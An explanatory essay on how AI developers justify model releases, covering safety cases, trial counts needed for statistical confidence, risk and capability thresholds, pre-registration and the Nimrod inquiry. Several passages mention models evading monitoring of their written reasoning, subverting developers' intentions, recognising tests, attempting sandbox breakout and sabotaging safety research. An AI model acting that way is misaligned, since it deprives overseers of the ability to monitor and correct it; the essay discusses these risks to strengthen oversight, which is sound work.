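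The 55% isn't the probability that the model is safe. A safe model can have a flawed safety case, as METR found when it agreed with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6 but rejected much of the evidence. The 55% doesn't measure risk either, since someone can be 95% sure that a risk is acceptable without saying how large a risk they would accept. The individual figures are also expert guesses, and nobody has a long record of AI safety cases that would show how often claims made with 80% confidence turn out to be true.

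### Why developers are turning to arguments

A fixed limit works best with a test that stays useful for years, but developers keep having to retire tests because their models pass them. The case for a release also increasingly depends on how the model, its filters, its monitoring and the company's security work together, which no single score covers. Anthropic's policy now refers to "a strong argument" for similar reasons. Goemans and colleagues point out that developers who rely on test results are already making an implicit argument.

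Safety cases from older industries don't transfer easily to AI. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (January 2026) explain that traditional engineers design a system to a specification and can expect it to behave predictably, whereas AI developers discover much of what a model can do after training it. A company that builds a product on another company's model may not control when that model changes.

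Lee and colleagues propose a common set of types for claims, arguments and evidence, along with four reusable patterns for problems that come up often in AI:

- Developers discover new abilities during testing and have to extend the argument to cover them.
- There is no agreed right answer to test against, so developers compare the system's risk with that of the process it replaces.
- The model changes, and developers have to work out which claims still hold.
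- Developers have to decide whether a measured risk is below an acceptable threshold.

The paper's case study is an AI system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. Officials may have no certified set of correct decisions to check the system against, but they could argue that it is no worse than the people who did the job before. That comparison might be reasonable for routine contracts, but it gives little reassurance if the earlier process was unfair. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons weaken the safety argument's logical foundation.

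They also describe supporting software. One tool would help developers build and update a case, another would help government bodies or accredited reviewers check it, and a registry would store approved cases so that overseers could compare them. Shared patterns would make missing steps easier to spot. But someone would still have to supply the threshold for the threshold pattern, and a company could fill in a standard template without thinking much about its own model.

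### How OpenAI uses safety cases

On September 28, 2026, the day it confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any advanced run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because the complexity added by each new level of capability makes it hard to write them as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

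According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants several senior people, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review each safety case and to have individual power to veto the training run. The leaders responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. That would give them a personal reason to take it seriously, though the leaders and reviewers would all still work for the company that wants the model.

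The guidelines still include pass marks. OpenAI also recommends tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested and setting specific levels that would block a training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use inside the company or public release.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent. A central system called Control Room authorises each request to the model and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Control Room can enforce the requirement for a safety case, but the quality of the case depends on the people who approve it.

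On November 18, OpenAI described its process from training to public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. During research, OpenAI is less certain how the model will behave, so it relies more on isolation and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the test environment. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system.

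OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its judgements about whether the protections at each stage are sufficient, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The wording doesn't specify which decisions must go to either body.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a completed safety case for any of its models. The November account doesn't give what evidence a model needs to pass each review or how many cases reviewers have rejected. Outsiders can't tell which claim in GPT-6.1 Astra's safety case failed, or whether it had a full one.

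Some of the claims behind OpenAI's safety cases will get an outside check. On November 16, the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

- Training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
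- Demanding tests and red-teaming don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

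### Who decides when the argument is strong enough?

The main objection to safety cases is that developers must still decide whether the argument is good enough, just as they had to decide whether a score was, and that also requires a sufficiency criterion. The top-level claim in the cyber template depends on an acceptable level of risk, which Goemans and colleagues leave for others to decide. They express that level in words because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one. The template also needs a pass mark at its lowest level, for the apprentices' score.

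Established industries hold safety arguments to outside standards. A British safety case, for example, must meet one set by the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety. The regulator generally treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable. Below those limits, operators must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

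OpenAI's November 30 proposal for shared standards specified neither the first capability threshold nor the evidence that would show that people can monitor a model well enough to cross that threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

Defenders of safety cases reply that an explicit argument shows where its authors used judgement, so critics can challenge those judgements. Suppose two reviewers disagree about the model that solved 20% of the hacking exercises. If they see only the company's approval, they can do little more than decide whether to trust it. With the full argument, they might find that they disagree only about elicitation, and ask a third team to try to raise the score.

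OpenAI's plans for outside assessment already include claims specific enough to criticise. One of Apollo's four claims is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion. OpenAI's own tests found that GPT-6.2 Astra was in some cases better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning, according to a passage from the card quoted by thezvi. That doesn't refute the claim, since monitors may still catch the behaviour that matters most, but it gives Apollo a possible weakness to investigate. If OpenAI had claimed only that its combined protections were "sufficient", the finding's effect on that conclusion would be much less clear.

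This reply is convincing for disagreements about facts, which more testing can often narrow. It is weaker for disagreements about how much risk to accept, because people can agree on every claim in the argument and still accept different levels of risk. It also works only if critics can read the argument. As long as OpenAI keeps its safety cases private, only its staff and the assessors it chooses can look for weak steps in them.

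### The Nimrod safety case

A detailed argument can also make a dangerous system look safe. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave led the inquiry into the accident, which reported in 2009. His *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

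The Nimrod already had a safety case. It was produced between April 2001 and March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry passages in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry found that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave later told the *Piper 25* Oil & Gas UK Conference that the ministry had outsourced the work, which produced a large amount of paperwork describing the aircraft as safe.

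The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case therefore became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", in the words of the inquiry, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The people who wrote it were documenting a conclusion they already believed, so they had little reason to look for evidence against it.

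A good safety record can mislead even when it is accurate. The inquiry noted that someone who looked only at past incidents could have called the Piper Alpha platform and the space shuttle Challenger safe the day before each disaster, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. AI developers have much shorter records, and each new model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked. A team that starts writing a safety case after the company has announced a launch date faces much the same temptation as the Nimrod's engineers, with more commercial pressure.

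There is little firm evidence on how well safety cases prevent accidents. Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases are effective regulatory tools. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a reply to one prominent critic, Wilkinson accepts that the evidence isn't rigorous but explains that it is hard to show that a safety case prevented a major accident, because such accidents are rare and have many causes. He adds that experienced practitioners already know most of the weaknesses of safety cases and have largely dealt with them in well-established systems such as Britain's.

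The Nimrod inquiry didn't reject safety cases. It concluded that if the engineers had prepared theirs with proper skill and care, they would have found the fire risk, and the aircraft and its crew would not have been lost. An AI developer could guard against the same failure by paying a separate team to argue that the model is unsafe, and by publishing the objections its own team couldn't answer.

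## What criteria would make a release report informative?

The approval in a release report is informative only if some test result would have led to a different decision. A developer that wants its approval to be informative must therefore decide, before testing, which results would lead it not to release the model.

### From a tolerable amount of harm to a number of tests

The calculation starts with a particular harm, such as a chatbot giving someone working instructions for breaking into a computer network. The developer then decides how much of that harm to tolerate and estimates how often users will make requests that could lead to it. If it would accept 50 such answers a year and expects 5 million relevant requests, it can tolerate 10 harmful answers per million requests:

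50 / 5,000,000 = 1 / 100,000

Next, the developer chooses how confident it must be that the true rate is below this limit. For 95% confidence, the rule of three gives about 300,000 independent trials with no harmful answers. One harmful answer would raise the number to about 474,000. The developer should decide beforehand whether it may then extend the test or must fix the model and start again, because an unsafe model is more likely to pass if staff can keep extending the test until it does.

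These inputs also determine when the approval stops applying. If use tripled to 15 million relevant requests a year, 50 harmful answers would be a rate of one in 300,000, and the developer would need about 900,000 trials without a harmful answer. The developer has to define "relevant" carefully, because counting homework questions would make the harm rate look much lower without reducing the number of dangerous answers users receive.

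Few developers could run 300,000 independent trials for every serious harm, and that is three times the most that Kaur considers feasible. When the required number is above that limit, Kaur wants the developer to state that a test with no failures can't certify the model, and to say what other evidence it relies on.

A developer could test each layer of protection separately. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to at most one request in 1,000, and a filter that checks answers before users see them misses at most one in 100 of the harmful ones. Then at most one request in 100,000 leads to harm. About 3,000 trials of the model and 300 of the filter, all without a failure, would support each limit at 95% confidence and both together at no less than 90%. But the filter has to catch the harmful answers that attackers actually get out of the model, not just typical harmful text. A disguise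 that gets a request past the model may also get the answer past the filter, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

### How strong the evidence has to be

The usual 95% confidence level is a convention that ignores the cost of being wrong. Kaur instead derives the required strength of evidence from two costs, that of releasing an unsafe model and that of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. The loss ratio, *L*, is the first cost divided by the second. Releasing the model is the better choice if

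P(unsafe) × cost of unsafe release ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of needless delay

Rearranging this shows that the odds that the model is unsafe must be no higher than 1/*L*. Those odds equal the odds before the test, *O*₀, multiplied by the test's likelihood ratio, Λ. The highest likelihood ratio that justifies release, τ, is therefore

τ = 1 / (*L* × *O*₀)

If a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as acceptable, then *L* is 100, *O*₀ is 1 and τ is 0.01. The test has to cut the odds that the model is unsafe to a hundredth, which leaves about a 1% chance that it is. If acceptable models cause the harm half as often as unsafe ones, this takes 915 clean trials for an unsafe rate of one in 100, 9,204 for one in 1,000 and 92,097 for one in 10,000.

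Kaur's table of permitted claims shows how many clean trials a developer needs for each claim, under the same assumption about acceptable models.

| Claim | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The harm rate is below a stated upper bound | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds that the model is unsafe have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
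| An unsafe model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If a model produces no harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts, its developer could claim a tenfold drop in the odds that the model is unsafe, provided that unsafe models cause the harm being tested once in 100 requests. If unsafe models cause it only once in 10,000 requests, the developer could report only an upper bound on the model's rate of harm.

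But requiring a perfect score would block nearly every acceptable model along with the unsafe ones. A model that fails once in 200 requests, which is acceptable in the first column, would get through 915 trials without a failure only about 1% of the time. A larger test that allows some failures distinguishes acceptable models from unsafe ones much better. With 5,000 trials and a limit of 29 harmful answers, the acceptable model would pass about 82% of the time and an unsafe one less than 0.1% of the time. Even a result of exactly 29 harmful answers would cut the odds that the model is unsafe to less than a hundredth of what they were before the test.

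### Who should choose the values

The formula doesn't set the values of *L* and *O*₀, so a developer could choose them to suit itself. If it put the odds that its model is unsafe at one to 200 and kept *L* at 100, τ would be 2, and any τ of 1 or more justifies release without a test. A developer should therefore publish its starting odds and the reasons for them, such as the failure rates of earlier models, or let an outside body set the odds.

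The loss ratio is also a judgement about other people's interests. The public would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe, while the company loses sales from a delay. Patients and researchers may also lose if a useful model arrives late. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Regulators would have to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much to spend on reducing risk, and choose how cautious to be when all the estimates are uncertain.

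Other industries have answered these questions very differently. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some regulators are stricter about large accidents than the number of deaths alone would suggest. The Dutch nuclear limit is one in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths and one in 10 million for 100 deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times rarer. Maritime regulators adopted aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths and used company revenue to measure the benefits. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect scientific advances.

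Disagreement about the loss ratio affects the size of the test less than disagreement about what rate of harm is unsafe. At an unsafe rate of one in 1,000, raising *L* from 100 to 1,000 increases the number of clean trials required from 9,204 to about 13,800. If one side sets the unsafe rate at one in 1,000 and the other at one in 10,000, the number differs by a factor of ten. Regulators should therefore spend more of their effort on deciding what rate of harm is tolerable.

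### Thresholds for risk and thresholds for capability

A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as a limit on how much a model may raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, because they can test a model's abilities more reliably than they can estimate its effect on the world. In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still described companies' thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capability.

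Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk because a model's danger also depends on whether criminals can use it and how well their targets are defended. Koessler and colleagues also point out that companies tend to ask whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe without asking how likely that is, which can make a capability threshold too strict. Risk thresholds let regulators compare different dangers on one scale without tying companies to particular safeguards. But there is little data from past incidents, and a company that must stay under a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. A partial remedy is to ask different experts about each step of an attack, so that none of them controls the final figure.

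Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first set a risk threshold and model how a capability could lead to harm. It would then work out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that threshold, and base its decisions mainly on that capability threshold. They think risk estimates should, for now, inform these decisions but not determine them.

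Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried this for cyberattacks. For each kind of attack, they calculated

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They then subtracted the harm expected without AI. Their central estimate was that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion of extra harm a year. Access controls would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its public-access level to keep that figure below $1 billion.

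Such figures may seem falsely precise. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that a single score can hide uncertainty, and this one depends on many guesses by the researchers who produced it. It also scales with an estimate of global cybercrime damage that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. A developer can check whether the decision changes anywhere in the plausible range. At the bottom of the damage range, the extra harm from public access is still about $14 billion, or about $4 billion if AI also helped defenders cancel all the extra phishing and other common crime. Both figures exceed the $1 billion limit, though the guesses about how much AI helps attackers could still be wrong. Whether access restricted to trusted customers would stay within the limit depends on the assumptions, and Anterola and colleagues don't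 claim to know.

They also propose a capability threshold that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Testers would fix the number of attempts, the software and a budget of 100 million tokens in advance. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. GPT-5.5 then did so in two of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in six.

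A flaw in the proposal shows why the exact wording of a criterion matters. It requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result. But with the interval it uses, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. Requiring the lower end to be above 5% would solve this. GPT-5.5's was about 2.5%, so it would have stayed below that threshold, while Mythos Preview's was about 26%, well above it. Ten attempts are also too few to clear a model, because one that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten about 35% of the time.

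For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues decided that the evidence couldn't support a number. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that nobody can measure how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. No single existing test covers the whole process, still distinguishes between the best models, and has been validated across companies. Anthropic came closest with trials that compared experts' plans made with and without its models. Claude Opus 4 improved scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 improved them 1.97-fold, just below a limit of 2 set in advance. But Anthropic used small samples and gave no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell whether Opus 4.5 was really below the limit.

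### Fixing the rule before the results

Researchers in medicine and psychology often pre-register their studies, which means they record their hypotheses and methods before they see the data. Kaur recommends that AI developers pre-register the harms they will test for, the rates they want to detect, how they will choose prompts and how the results will affect the release decision. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". It also found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent safety effect, so a developer should register the grader and scoring rules as well as the pass mark.

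*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a team that built a detector for faults in AI agents and first ran it without letting it affect the live system. The team pre-registered rules for when the detector could start to intervene, froze its methods of analysis, and promised to report negative results. The rules overrode the more convenient interpretation three times. This shows that a working team can bind itself this way, but nobody outside the team checked whether it had followed the rules.

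The criteria's wording also has to leave little room for interpretation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a good test, which is whether several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model had crossed the threshold. A developer could try this test on an old model before using the threshold on a new one.

Publishing a rule may encourage developers to train models to pass the test. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping the prompts secret, and Kaur wants independent bodies to hold the prompts. Developers can still train on similar prompts, so testers should also try new kinds of attack.

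A fixed test can also become useless within months, which is partly why Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance. But when models pass a test, a developer can keep the same limit on tolerable harm and replace only the test, registering the new one before using it. The rule should also cover cases where no good test is available, for instance by requiring the developer to treat the model as dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, since users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release.

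### What a report should contain

A release report that met these conditions would include the following:

- The decision rule, the date on which the developer fixed it, and any later changes.
- The strongest claim that the evidence permits, even if it is only an upper bound.
- The time, tools and computing budget that testers used to bring out the model's abilities, and how often the same test caught a model known to be unsafe. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching this effort to what realistic attackers could manage.
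- The safety margin. If attackers might double the model's score, the limit for the tested score should be half the dangerous level.
- The conditions of use, including the safeguards, who has access and the expected number of relevant requests.
- The people who could have refused the release. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, another version of SaferAI's study of twelve companies, found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto.
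- The events that would reopen the decision, such as a new jailbreak, a sharp rise in use or an expiry date.

Kaur's 22-field reporting template covers the statistical part of this list. A developer would fill it in for each harm and each model. The table shows a shortened entry for an imaginary chatbot.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Working instructions for breaking into a computer network |
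| Procedure | Fixed prompts, one answer each, all safeguards on |
| Trials | 10,000 prompts: 1,000 templates, 10 versions of each |
| Harmful answers | 0 |
| Correlation within a template | 0.1, estimated from an earlier model |
| Upper bound if prompts were independent | 1 in 3,300 |
| Upper bound allowing for templates | 1 in 2,300 |
| Required likelihood ratio (τ) | 0.01, from a loss ratio of 100 and even odds |
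| Harm rate of an unsafe model | 1 in 1,000, measured on a deliberately weakened model |
| Harm rate of an acceptable model | 1 in 2,000, measured on an earlier model |
| Likelihood ratio achieved | 0.03 |
| Claim permitted | The odds that the model is unsafe have fallen to a tenth or less |
| Coverage | English only |

The chatbot gave no harmful answers but missed the standard because the odds fell only to about a thirty-third, not the required hundredth. If the developer had treated the prompts as independent, its 10,000 would have exceeded the 9,204 required, and it would have released the model. To meet the standard, the developer needs about 320 more templates with no harmful answers. Even then, the evidence would cover only English, and the assumed harm rates would still be uncertain. At a harm rate of one in 1,000, the weakened model would have produced only about ten harmful answers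 in the same test.

Kaur notes that companies already have most of the information the template requires. Publishing a decision rule is a greater commercial risk, because a company may then have to delay a model while a rival with a vaguer policy releases a similar one. In April 2026, for example, GPT-5.5 crossed OpenAI's threshold for High cyber capability, and OpenAI added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the simulated network attack, but Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, so its decision to restrict access was voluntary.

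Anterola and colleagues argue that common minimum thresholds would reduce the pressure on companies to match the least careful one. These thresholds would need an enforcer, which California's law doesn't provide. They should also compare each model's risk with a fixed baseline instead of with the last model or a competitor's, because small increases in risk compound. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% would multiply it by about 2.6.

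### When nobody can estimate a rate

This kind of calculation isn't possible for some risks. Nobody knows how often a model with hidden aims would try to sabotage its developer's safety research, and tests may not reveal it. A developer can still set a criterion that the model could fail.

Safety engineers sometimes use rules such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life", which Ziosi and colleagues give as an example of a safety goal. For an AI model, testers could switch off each safeguard in turn and have a red team attempt sabotage with a model trained to cooperate. The developer would release the real model only if the remaining safeguards stopped every attempt before it caused serious damage. Applying this rule would not require an estimate of the probability of sabotage. The developer would set the red team's time and access in advance, and an outside reviewer would judge the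 results. The main weakness is that several safeguards could fail together, especially if they all rely on the model's written reasoning.

A developer could also adopt the British rule of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. That rule needs an upper limit on risk, because a developer could do everything practicable and still leave an intolerable risk. If nobody can put a number on the limit, the developer could instead rule out particular actions, such as giving a model unsupervised control over its own monitoring.

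Developers could also compare their options under several plausible futures, as planners do for climate risks. They might consider full release, restricted release and delay, and ask how each would turn out if the model were trustworthy, if it had hidden aims, or if someone stole its weights. Restricted release might be the best choice if it does tolerably well in all three cases, even if full release would be better if the model were trustworthy. Ziosi and colleagues caution that this method is largely untested for advanced AI.

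Regulators in other fields approve designs for systems that don't yet exist and so can't be tested directly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) explains that these regulators rely on earlier systems, evidence about components and mature theory, and judge whether the case is reasonable by comparing it with precedent. AI developers have earlier models and can test individual safeguards, but they have no mature theory of how a model's training determines its behaviour. They can partly make up for this by considering a narrower use of the model. A developer that can't justify giving a model broad access to its internal systems might be able to justify letting it write code in a sealed environment, where people review every change before it runs.
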